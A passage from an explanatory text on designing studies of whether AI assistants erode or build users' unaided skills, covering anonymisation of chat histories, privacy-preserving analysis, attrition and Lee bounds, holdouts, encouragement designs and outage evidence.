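Pupils have further protection. Chatterji and colleagues excluded everyone who gave an age under 18, so a sample built the same way would miss many of the 16- to 18-year-olds in the Estonian study. In the United States, Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accepted contract terms that bar it from using student or teacher data to train or improve models, apart from specific research and safety data. The terms require additional review for memory, profiling and tracking, and a month-by-month record of a pupil's skills would probably involve at least one of these. They cover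 only Claude for Teachers, which has no tools for students, but Microsoft adopted similar terms with a wider scope. The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude for Teachers* reports that Anthropic also plans to study the product's effects in Detroit's public schools.

### Why a long history is hard to anonymise

Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but removing names from users' histories may not be enough to make the histories anonymous. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three criteria. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or infer something specific about an individual from the data. Data is safely anonymous if it meets all three criteria and needs further analysis if it doesn't.

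Long histories are likely to fail on the first criterion. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that a larger and more detailed record is more likely to be unique. Suppose a record contains 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone used the assistant on each of 30 days, and each fact is true of half of all users, independently of the others. That gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible records. Among 700 million users, the programmer would share her record with 0.65 other people on average, and the chance that her record is unique is e^(−0.65), or 52 percent. With 40 facts, that chance is 99.9 percent. Real habits are correlated, so it would take more facts than this to reach the same chance, but six months of work contain about 125 days, each with its own topics, times and message counts.

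A colleague who knows when the programmer was on holiday and which week she spent moving a database might be able to pick out her row, which would also contain her test scores.

The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital gives extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, and whether the data is anonymous for the institute depends on whether the institute itself could identify anyone. Similarly, coded histories might be anonymous for a university that had no realistic way to identify people, but they would still be personal data for the developer, which can match the codes to accounts. If the university worked on the developer's behalf, the data would be personal for both.

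These rules may still change. The consultation on anonymisation ran until 30 October 2026, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the EU was also discussing the legal concept of personal data. For now, a study that follows individuals should probably plan on *pseudonymised* data, in which a code replaces each name and someone else keeps the key. The research guidelines permit this when anonymised data would not serve the purpose, but pseudonymised data is still personal data for anyone who can access the key.

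### Ways to make the link

Developers and researchers have several ways to study chats, either without reading them or by reading them with the user's permission. Only some of these methods can connect one person's sessions to that person's unaided score.

| Arrangement | Per-person link to a test score? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate-only analysis | No | Can't show whether people with a given habit score lower |
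| Automated classifiers | Yes, if each label keeps a user code | Labelling errors that are hard to detect |
| Secure data environment | Yes, but only inside it | Covers only people with a matching outside record |
| Consented panel | Yes | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Differential privacy | No, only averages over many people | Noise that grows with the number of questions |
| Data donation | Yes, even across rival assistants | Few donors, who choose what to give |

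Anthropic's system for aggregate-only analysis is Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers set questions about it, leaving out private details. The system groups similar answers, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has Claude summarise the rest. A final check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the summaries and counts.

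Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, and it sorted 19,476 synthetic chats into the right broad categories 94 percent of the time, against 5 percent for random guessing. But Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* rules out analysing any individual's behaviour. Suppose half of version B's users mostly ask for finished code, and half of its users pass the unaided test. These totals would be the same if everyone who asked for code failed, if they all passed, or if asking made no difference. The developer could use Clio to describe how people use each version, and could test each version's users separately, but could not find out which habits go with low scores.

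Clio also cannot track how the same people change over time. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, including METR, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that each study used its own random sample, which makes it hard to identify people by combining studies. It also says that Anthropic would revisit its privacy analysis if it ever supported longitudinal research.

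Researchers also need to word their questions carefully, because Claude will find a problem in every conversation if asked to. A question like "Where did the user show a lack of understanding?" would make every user look confused. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that errors from badly worded questions are hard to catch because nobody can read the chats.

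A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats, that Clio's layered protections can leak private information.

Chatterji and colleagues used software to remove identifying details from ChatGPT messages, and language models to label each message by topic, purpose and other attributes. No researcher read the messages. If the labels keep a user code, researchers can use the same method to build a monthly history for each person and join it to test scores.

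Tracking one person over time would take many more messages per person than Chatterji and colleagues needed. Their main sample contained one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, too few to follow anybody. Another sample contained up to six messages from each of roughly 130,000 users. If half of a programmer's messages ask for a solution, an estimate from six of them has a typical error of √(0.25/6), or about 20 percentage points. Reducing the error to 5 points takes 100 messages, so tracking her monthly with that precision would take 100 messages each month.

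The labels also contain errors. Chatterji and colleagues compared theirs with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them. But in Anthropic's pilot, some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude chats, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A developer could check its labels more reliably by asking a few hundred study members for permission to have people read and label their chats.

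**A secure data environment.** To compare how people in different occupations use ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues linked usage to outside records. A vendor obtained publicly available employment and education data for about 130,000 users and held it in a "data clean room", where two parties can run agreed calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A committee of six co-authors, and then the data partner, had to approve each query that used the outside data. The system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, and the vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

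Unaided test scores could replace the employment records. The system would join each person's scores to that person's labelled history, and researchers would receive only averages. A minimum group size of 100 users would reduce precision only slightly, because detecting an effect of 0.2 SD already takes much larger groups. It would mainly prevent researchers from studying small subgroups, where the results would be too noisy to trust anyway. Sample selection is a more serious limitation. Chatterji and colleagues warn that users with available employment records may not be representative, and they also excluded people who had opted out of training. People worried about AI's effect on their skills might opt out more often.

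With people's consent, a developer can question or test them and link the results to their usage. Anthropic interviews Claude users on its consumer plans. For interviews since 23 March 2026, it says it may combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of their usage, and may analyse one person's answers from several studies together to see how their views change. This gives it repeated measurements of the same people, but the answers are opinions and the usage data is aggregated. Anthropic says on a separate help page that it stores interviews for up to five years.

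A panel for measuring unaided competence would replace the interview with a test and ask users for permission to use a detailed history. If one invited user in ten agreed, recruiting 800 people per version would take 8,000 invitations. The developer can send that many, but the people who agree may well be more confident in their skills than those who decline.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. A calculation is differentially private, with parameter ε, if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. Average test scores are much easier to protect this way than text. Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy difficult to apply to Clio because Clio produces text, though Annamalai and colleagues mention a system called Urania that offers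 formal guarantees.

On a test scored from 0 to 100, one person can move the average of n people by at most 100/n points. The standard differential privacy method adds Laplace noise with a scale of 100/(nε) to the average. For 400 people and ε = 1, the scale is 0.25 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, the noise raises the standard error of the average from 1 point to only 1.06.

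For one person, the same formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 141 points on a 100-point test, which is too much to label individuals. The privacy limit also restricts how many averages researchers can compute. If they divide ε = 1 equally among 50 averages, the noise in each rises to about 18 points, so they would have to decide beforehand which few comparisons matter.

**Data donation.** Users can also download their chats from each assistant they use, give them to researchers, and agree to be tested. Of these arrangements, only this one can cover both of the programmer's personal accounts and the competitor's assistant. It can't recover chats she has deleted, and she may remove others before donating. Work chats usually need her employer's permission too. Few people will go to this trouble, so donors are likely to be a small and unusual group.

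A few hundred donors could still improve a much larger study by showing how use of rival assistants changes with use of the developer's own, which is the b in the earlier formula. If b were −0.4 among donors, an analysis of the developer's logs alone would measure only 60 percent of the effect per hour. The developer could correct for this as long as b is similar among people who did not donate.

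## Users who leave or skip the test

A developer may have the programmer's consent and a full record of her sessions but still have no score for her at month six. She may have stopped using the assistant and be ignoring the developer's emails. She may use it every day but decline to take a twenty-minute test without it. Or she may have deleted her account, which, like the lost cookies in the previous section, leaves the developer unable to match her score to her version. All of these are *attrition*, the loss of study members before researchers can measure the outcome.

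Attrition can bias the results as well as shrink the sample, because users may leave, skip the test or delete their chats for reasons related to the skill under study. A programmer who has learned Python may cancel because she no longer needs help. One who suspects that her skills have slipped has a reason to avoid a test, and some people refuse to work without AI at all. Someone embarrassed by months of copied code may delete the chats that contain it.

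A little evidence suggests that assistance affects willingness to be tested. In the first fraction trial by Liu and colleagues, people who had just lost their assistant skipped 20 percent of the test problems, compared with 11 percent in the control group. In the improved trial, the figures were 10 and 7 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Still, people who give up on single problems may also give up on a whole test.

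Records can also disappear at different rates in different groups. *Good Question!* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 33,600 online questions to receive zero, one or two extra upvotes. Four weeks later, 32.8 percent of the questions with no extra upvotes were missing from the data, mostly because they had been deleted, compared with 28.5 percent of those with two. Approval apparently made people less likely to delete their questions. An assistant version that makes users feel competent could likewise make them less likely to delete their chats.

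### Why retention does not measure benefit

Companies often judge a product by its retention, the share of users who are still active after a given time. Retention is easy to measure and matters for revenue, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a version of the product leaves people more able to work alone.

Suppose everyone on version A is still using it at month six, and they average 62 on the unaided test. On version B, 30 percent have left. If they left because they had learned enough, they might average 75 and the people who stayed 60, which gives version B an overall average of 64.5, higher than A's. If they left because they were getting nowhere, they might average 50 and the people who stayed 66. Version B's overall average would then be 61.2, slightly lower than A's, with the same 70 percent retention.

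Testing only active users makes version B look 2 points behind in one case, when it is really 2.5 points ahead, and 4 points ahead in the other, when it is really 0.8 points behind. A version could even raise retention by harming users, since someone who can no longer do her job without the assistant will find it hard to cancel.

Leaving the assistant does not damage an intention-to-treat comparison as long as leavers still accept the invitation to the test.

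### Equal response rates are not enough

Random assignment makes the two groups alike when the study starts, but the users who turn up for the test at month six may differ between groups.

Suppose neither version of the assistant affects skill, and each group is half strong users, who would score 70, and half weak users, who would score 50. Under version A, half of the strong users and half of the weak users take the test, so the average is 60. Version B gives blunter feedback, which encourages the strong users and discourages the weak ones, so 70 percent of the strong and 30 percent of the weak take the test. The average is then 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64. Version B appears to have raised skill by 4 points, even though the response rate is 50 percent in both groups.

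*The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to running experiments on the internet, warns that different kinds of people can drop out of two groups even when the totals match. Researchers still tend to be reassured by similar totals. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion by voice assistants, lost 29 percent of its 870 participants. A test for differences in dropout between its four conditions gave p = 0.064, which the paper takes as a sign that dropout was unrelated to condition. A p-value so close to the usual 0.05 threshold is weak evidence that even the totals were similar, and the test doesn't check whether different kinds of people left each condition.

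### How far the missing people could move the result

The most cautious calculation gives every missing person in one group a score of 100 and every missing person in the other group 0, and then does the reverse. With half of each group missing, the true difference between versions could lie about 50 points either way. With only 5 percent missing, the range is still about 5 points either way, which is larger than most plausible differences between versions.

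*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) found a narrower range by adding one assumption. The study looked at Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. A lottery decided who could enrol, but wages exist only for people with jobs, and the programme changed who had a job. Missing test scores pose the same problem, because scores exist only for users who take the test.

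Suppose 40 percent of version A's users and 50 percent of version B's users take the test. The *monotonicity* assumption is that everyone who would take the test under A would also take it under B. Version A's test-takers are then all people who would take the test under both versions. Because users are randomly assigned, such people also make up about 40 percent of version B's users. The remaining test-takers in B, about 10 percent of its users, take the test only because they had B. About a fifth (0.10 / 0.50) of B's test-takers therefore have no counterpart among A's test-takers.

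Nobody knows which fifth of version B's test-takers would have skipped the test under A. *Lee's bounds* cover the two extremes by comparing B with A twice, once without B's lowest-scoring fifth and once without its highest-scoring fifth. If scores follow a bell curve, removing a fifth from one end moves the average by 0.35 SD. So if B's test-takers are 0.10 SD ahead, the effect on people who would take the test under either version could be between −0.25 and +0.45 SD.

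If 50 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other respond, the developer removes the highest or lowest 4 percent of scores from the first group, which moves its average by 0.09 SD. A measured lead of 0.10 SD could then be anything from 0.01 to 0.19 SD, before allowing for sampling error.

| Response, B and A | Share of B's test-takers removed | Possible shift either way, with monotonicity | Possible shift without it |
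|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 0 | No limit |
| 50% and 48% | 4% | 0.09 SD | No limit |
| 50% and 40% | 20% | 0.35 SD | No limit |
| 90% and 90% | 0% | 0 | 0.43 SD |
| 90% and 88% | 2% | 0.05 SD | 0.47 SD |
| 90% and 80% | 11% | 0.21 SD | 0.62 SD |

The last column shows how much the bounds depend on monotonicity. Without that assumption, both groups may contain people who responded only because of their version, so the developer has to trim both. If the two response rates add up to 100 percent or less, there may be nobody who would have responded under both versions, and the bounds don't rule out any values.

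Monotonicity is hard to defend here because a version that teaches well might make some users confident enough to take the test and lead others to leave and ignore the invitation. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) conditions on what researchers know about people at the start, such as their baseline scores, so the direction of the effect on test-taking can differ between, say, beginners and experts. But *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) points out that it may still be too strong to require everyone with the same recorded characteristics to react in the same direction.

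Conditioning on baseline scores also narrows the range. With response rates of 50 and 40 percent, the possible shift falls from 0.35 to 0.25 SD if baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.7 and the gap in response rates is the same at every baseline level.

The bounds are most useful when few people are missing and the effect is large. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) lost about 5 percent of participants in each of its first two studies, with uneven losses between conditions, and the AI's advantage stayed above zero at both bounds. A developer's situation is likely to be closer to that of *Good Question!*, which was missing a third of its records. There, trimming 6 percent was enough to make the bounds for two upvotes include zero.

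A developer should calculate the bounds even when the gap in response rates between groups is not statistically significant. With 800 people invited per group and about half responding, a gap of 4 percentage points could be due to chance, but it could still shift the estimated difference in scores by up to 0.16 SD. The bounds also don't cover people who would refuse the test under either version, and these may include the people with the most to lose from taking it.

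### Getting scores from reluctant people

It is better to lose fewer people in the first place. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-session trial of personalised language models, paid $20 an hour plus $4 for completing every session, and sent three reminders to finish each one. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed the fifth. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), a writing experiment, offered a chance to win one of 20 prizes of more than £30 for completing a follow-up survey, and 159 of its 342 participants returned. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to payment alone, but guaranteed pay for each test seems the safer choice.

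Payment reduces bias only if it attracts the people who would otherwise refuse. If it mostly attracts people who were already confident, the response rate rises and the bias may get worse.

*The Online Laboratory* suggests starting with a phase that is identical for everyone, so that people likely to quit do so before they can react to their treatment. A developer could assign versions of the assistant only to people who have taken a baseline test and agreed to take later ones. The results would then apply only to users willing to be tested.

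The developer can choose a random sample of the people who still don't respond and try much harder to recruit them. Suppose 400 of the 800 people invited take the test. The developer picks 100 of the other 400 at random, telephones them, offers £100 and lets them choose the hour, and 90 agree. Each of the 90 stands for about 4.4 of the 400 people who didn't take the test at first, so the effective response rate is 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95 percent. If the other group reaches 94 percent, Lee's bounds allow the estimate to shift by only 0.03 SD.

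This costs £9,000 per group in payments. It also raises the standard error of the comparison from 0.07 to 0.08 SD, because 90 people now represent half the group. It is still worthwhile because it removes most of the uncertainty about refusers, although it assumes that the extra money and attention don't change how well people do. The monotonicity assumption also matters much less at 95 percent than at 50 percent.

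A cheaper remedy is inverse-probability weighting, the method from the comparison of heavy and light users, which here weights each person who takes the test by the inverse of their chance of taking it. The developer estimates that chance from past use, job and baseline score. In the invented example with blunt feedback, a strong user on version B would count 1/0.7 = 1.4 times and a weak one 1/0.3 = 3.3 times, which restores the correct average of 60. But this works only if the developer can tell strong from weak users without the final test. If users became strong or weak during the six months, the baseline score won't separate them. Weighting assumes that among people with the same records, those who refuse would have scored the same on average as those who accept, and the developer can't check this without the missing scores.

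Researchers can also include the test in something people have to attend, such as a school exam or a company's compulsory training day. But students can drop the course, and a test at work covers only people who still have the job. If one version of the assistant helps programmers keep their jobs or find better ones, it also changes who takes the test, which is the same problem Lee had with wages.

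### The MIT essay study

One of the most widely reported warnings about lasting harm from AI comes from a study with heavy attrition. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while an EEG headset recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. In a fourth session, the ChatGPT group wrote without it and the no-tools group wrote with it. Only 18 of the 54 people completed this session.

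Not all of the other 36 dropped out, since 18 of them were in the search-engine group, which had no fourth session. Of the 36 people who could have come, 18 did. The session was optional, for people who were available. Availability may have been unrelated to writing skill, but with so few people it would be hard to tell. The response rates of the two eligible groups add up to 100 percent however the 18 were divided between them, so without monotonicity Lee's bounds rule out nothing.

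The main problem with the crossover would remain even if every participant had attended. To test whether months of ChatGPT use affect unaided writing, we need to compare former ChatGPT users with people who have no such history, while both groups write without it. In the fourth session, everyone without that history was using ChatGPT, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of past use with the effect of having ChatGPT at that moment.

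The remaining option is to compare the former ChatGPT users with earlier sessions of the group that used no tools. Kosmyna and colleagues report that connectivity between brain regions was higher in the former users than in the no-tools group's first session, but lower than that group's later peaks. They interpret this as under-engagement after relying on AI. It could equally reflect a difference in practice, because the former users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the no-tools group had done it three times. Participants had also written about the fourth session's essay topics before, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that this familiarity could have affected the results.

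Brain connectivity does not measure writing ability. The human teachers and the AI judge gave the former ChatGPT users' unaided essays high scores, so the scores provide little evidence of lost competence. In the earlier sessions, ChatGPT users struggled to quote from essays they had just written, but this concerns their memory of an assisted essay. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper is inconsistent about quoting in the fourth session, with the former ChatGPT users ahead in the results section and behind in the discussion.

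The sample is also too small to detect subtle effects. If the 18 people were split evenly, comparing the two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 SD or more. Stanković and colleagues estimate that the full design needed about 159 participants.

The first three sessions give some evidence about what people do and remember while they use ChatGPT, but the fourth is a reason to run a better study. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that Kosmyna herself says the work can't address whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term. A follow-up could randomly split each original group before the last session, so that some former ChatGPT users and some people who had never used it in the study would write alone under the same conditions. It would also need to pay people enough that nearly all of them came back.

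## Withholding the assistant: holdouts, encouragement and outages

Measuring the access effect means comparing people who had an assistant with people who did not, so some people must go without one. In a *holdout*, a developer withholds the assistant from a randomly chosen group. For example, it could let a random half of the people who sign up for a new coding assistant start now, make the other half wait six months, and then invite everyone to the same unaided test. The difference in average scores estimates the access effect, provided the people who wait use no other assistant.

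Taking the assistant away from existing users instead measures the effect of stopping. If the junior programmer loses access after six months of use, she is compared with people who kept it. If lost skills return slowly, a test soon after she loses access would find little difference between them, even if the assistant had done real damage to their skills. But people who have never used AI are becoming scarce, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, expect that researchers will increasingly have to withdraw AI from people who already use it.

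### What a holdout costs

People in the holdout lose the assistant's help, which can be substantial. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company, some of whom got an AI that suggested replies. The AI raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by about 15 percent. New agents who had it from the start were resolving 2.5 chats per hour after two months, while agents who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

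Withholding such a tool may also be unfair. Managers at the company estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's pay. Those bonuses usually depended on measures like chats per hour, so agents in a holdout could earn less than colleagues who had the tool. Pupils in a holdout would sit the same exams as classmates who had the assistant.

Assigning access by lottery is easier to defend when there isn't enough for everyone. The support company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had limited licences and training places, so most agents had to wait anyway, but managers chose who went first. Drawing lots within each team would have created a holdout at little extra cost. The company did randomise a pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no information on who was in the control group.

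The developer also loses revenue. If a tenth of 10,000 held-out people would have paid $20 a month, six months of waiting costs it $120,000, plus whatever it loses from people who sign up with a competitor and stay there.

### Held-out users who turn to another assistant

Holdout members who use a rival assistant also weaken the experiment. If 90 percent of the access group use an AI assistant for coding and 50 percent of the holdout use a rival one, assignment changes use by only 40 percentage points. If every assistant lowers unaided scores by 0.1 SD, the two groups will differ by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 SD.

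In general, if assignment changes the share of people using an assistant by u, and use changes skill by d SDs, the required number of people per group is

16 / (u d)².

| Change in use caused by assignment | Difference between groups if d = 0.1 SD | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.10 SD | 1,600 |
| 80 points | 0.08 SD | 2,500 |
| 67 points (as at Middlebury) | 0.067 SD | 3,600 |
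| 40 points | 0.04 SD | 10,000 |
| 20 points | 0.02 SD | 40,000 |
| 5 points | 0.005 SD | 640,000 |

These numbers assume a perfectly reliable test. With a five-item test whose reliability is 0.5, they double, so the 10,000 becomes 20,000.

A developer that wants to withhold the assistant from fewer people can make the groups unequal. Comparing 6,250 held-out people with 25,000 who have access is as precise as comparing two groups of 10,000. This makes 3,750 fewer people wait for access but requires 11,250 more tests.

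Dividing the 0.04 SD by 0.4 recovers the true effect of 0.1 SD, but the developer can do this only if it knows how many people in both groups use any assistant. From its own logs, it would see 90 percent use in one group and none in the other, and 0.04 / 0.9 gives 0.044 SD, less than half the true effect. Contractor and Reyes had two proctors in each lab note on a seating chart any student using AI against the rules. They also asked students later which AI tools they had used. The developer can't watch 10,000 people at home for six months, so it would have to rely on surveys or on people who agree to have their devices monitored.

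The uncorrected 0.04 SD is still useful as an estimate of how much difference this product makes in a market where people can easily get another. A school deciding whether to ban AI altogether needs the corrected figure.

### METR's developers

Some people won't go without AI even for pay. METR (2026) reported in February that this had undermined its second experiment on AI and programming. The experiment measured speed, not skill, but a long holdout of programmers would face the same problem.

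In METR's first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI (95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent longer). The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first experiment, and covered more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

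With AI, the 10 returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

Its main reason is that the experiment lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting problems that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

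The estimate can change a lot when developers hold back tasks from the experiment. If AI saves 50 percent of the time on a fifth of tasks and 5 percent on the rest, the average saving is 14 percent. If developers hold back that fifth, the measured saving is 5 percent.

Developers made these choices before METR assigned the tasks, so the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted. Losing tasks after assignment is attrition, which harms the comparison more. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said their work quality differed between the two conditions, or that they could not tell how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

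Even with perfect compliance, this design could not measure an effect on skill, because each developer does both kinds of task with the same skills. METR is considering six other approaches, only one of which could provide the missing comparison.

| METR's alternative | What it involves | Could it measure the access effect on skill? |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive experiments | Shorter studies, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance | Only short-run effects |
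| Observational data | Usage statistics and transcripts | No, users choose how much to use AI |
| Questionnaires | Careful questions about productivity, combined with time-use studies | No, they record opinions |
| Fixed tasks | Everyone gets a set task, with or without AI | Not alone, but the tasks without AI could serve as an unaided test |
| Evaluations | Tests of what AI agents can do by themselves | No |
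| Assigning whole developers | Each person uses AI for all tasks or for none | Yes, if it lasts long enough |

METR warns that assigning each developer to a single condition would make more of them refuse and would reduce statistical power. In a study of skill, we can't tell which way the refusals would bias the result, because the people who refuse may be those whose unaided skills have declined most, or experts who have lost no skill and enjoy working faster.

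### Encouraging use instead of forbidding it

A developer that can't forbid use can still encourage or discourage it among randomly chosen users. In an *encouragement design*, it might send a random half of users weekly prompts, charge them less, give them free access or pay them to abstain, while leaving everyone free to decide whether to use the assistant. The logic-puzzle experiment similarly charged one group more for help than another.

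The estimated effect of use is the difference in test scores divided by the difference in use, as it was for the Middlebury students. Suppose free access raises the share of people who use an assistant from 50 to 70 percent, and the average unaided score falls by 0.03 SD. The estimated effect is then −0.03 / 0.2, or −0.15 SD.

This estimate applies only to the 20 percent of people who use the assistant when it is free and not otherwise. The experiment cannot measure the effect on the 50 percent who would use it anyway, who probably include most of the heavy users. The type of encouragement also determines whose behaviour changes. Free access affects people who are short of money, reminders affect people who would otherwise forget, and payment to abstain affects people who can do without the assistant for the amount offered.

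An encouragement design assumes that the encouragement affects skill only by changing how people use the assistant, and that nobody responds by doing the opposite of what it encourages. Weekly emails with debugging tips would violate the first assumption if the tips themselves taught people to debug, and the second if the emails annoyed some people so much that they stopped using the assistant.

Small violations become serious when the encouragement is weak. If prompts raise use by only 5 percentage points, the developer divides the difference in scores between groups by 0.05, which multiplies any error in that difference by 20. If the prompts themselves raise scores by 0.01 SD, perhaps by reminding people to practise, the estimated effect of use will be wrong by 0.2 SD. The measured change in use is also uncertain. With 800 people per group and about half of them using the assistant, its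 standard error is 2.5 points, so a true change of 5 points could easily appear as 1 or 9. That alone could make the estimated effect of use five times too large or about half its true size.

A gradual rollout can stand in for encouragement if its timing is more or less accidental. Brynjolfsson and colleagues were concerned that managers might have given the AI to strong or weak agents first, so they predicted when each agent would get it from the date the first person in that agent's team did. The estimated gain was 0.55 resolved chats per hour, compared with 0.30 in the main analysis. Nobody randomised the teams' dates, though, so this estimate assumes that teams which started early were not already improving faster for other reasons.

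### Paying people to abstain

Paying users to abstain can be a strong encouragement. In the summer of 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They measured loneliness and social life, but much of their procedure would suit a study of skill.

Of the 7,900 people screened, 1,250 met the criteria. Participants had to have used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, browse mainly in Chrome and accept $40 a week to abstain. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal ChatGPT use on a phone. The extension could not detect use of a rival assistant on a phone, so the study relied on participants to admit it.

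Among people who completed the final survey, 81 percent of the 14-day group and 92 percent of the one-day group had fully complied. This is far better than a holdout in which use differs between groups by 40 percentage points. With an 80-point difference, a study would need 2,500 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. But paying 2,500 people $40 a week for six months would cost $2.6 million, and people who accept $40 a week for two weeks may want more per week to give up AI for half a year.

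Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to abstain for a day partly so that both groups would drop out at similar rates, but the rates still differed. In the 14-day group, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, probably because the 14-day group stood to earn $80 for complying and the one-day group only $5.71. By Lee's bounds, this difference in dropout could shift the final scores by up to 0.25 SD either way, or 0.18 SD if baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.7. The reported effect on loneliness was smaller, at −0.10 SD. Weighting for attrition gave similar estimates, but this method works only if the recorded data explain who left. A study of skill should pay both groups the same for taking the test, whatever it pays for abstaining.

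Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group reported feeling 0.18 SD more competent than the control group, though nobody tested their actual competence. They also reported using AI less than the control group did, so a test at that point would have measured the combined effect of two weeks without AI and two weeks with less of it.

Some participants turned to friends, relatives and colleagues with questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. In a holdout of junior programmers, some would likewise ask a senior colleague. The access effect is therefore the difference between having the assistant and having whatever replaces it, which may be a good teacher.

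### Outages at a support centre

In an outage, everyone loses the assistant, including people who would never agree to give it up. A fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025 (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*), but OpenAI's chat logs cannot show what people did without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could study outages because the support company recorded every customer chat, with or without AI.

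The AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied was built on a GPT model from the era of GPT-3, and most agents who received it got it in late 2020 and early 2021. It normally gave no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and that share rose to almost 100 percent. The researchers identified such outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, from the AI firm's reports on its largest failures.

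They then compared how long chats took before and after an agent got the AI, separately for normal periods and outages. In normal periods, chats became about 10 to 15 percent shorter as soon as the agent had the AI, and they stayed that way. The average chat had taken 43 minutes, so this saved roughly 4 to 6 minutes per chat.

During outages, agents who had worked with the AI for one month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who had worked with it for three months were clearly faster. Across all outages, the estimated gains were equivalent to chats 15 to 25 percent shorter. Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely in their first month with it showed large gains during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them showed none.

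Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret this as lasting learning. If agents had only been copying suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed when the suggestions stopped. This is some of the best evidence that an assistant can teach people at work, because the agents served real customers and had worked with the assistant for months.

The size of the effect is suspicious, however, because taken literally, the estimates mean that agents saved more time with the AI off than with it on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy, that outages were "not necessarily random" and that agents may have received different kinds of chats during them. The analysis also assumes that outages are unrelated to workload. An outage caused by a load test probably wouldn't bias the estimates much, but systems also fail when many people use them at once. If outages tended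 to happen in busy hours, and agents rushed every chat by 10 percent in those hours, much of the time saved would come from rushing rather than learning.

Agents who did not yet have the AI worked some of the same hours, so if their chats also became shorter during outages, the cause was the workload. Haste does not explain the growth over three months as easily, unless later outages happened at busier times.

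The comparison between agents who followed the AI and those who ignored it is weaker, because agents who were keen to improve may have followed more suggestions and learned more from their managers. Shorter chats are also not always better, because an agent can finish early by giving up, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not know whether individual chats had solved the customer's problem.

A developer could remove the doubt about workload by briefly shutting off the assistant at random times for users who have agreed to this. Each user would lose an hour of help instead of six months. The outages would provide unaided scores on real work, but the developer would still need randomly assigned groups with different histories of access to estimate the access effect.

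### Colonoscopy before and after AI

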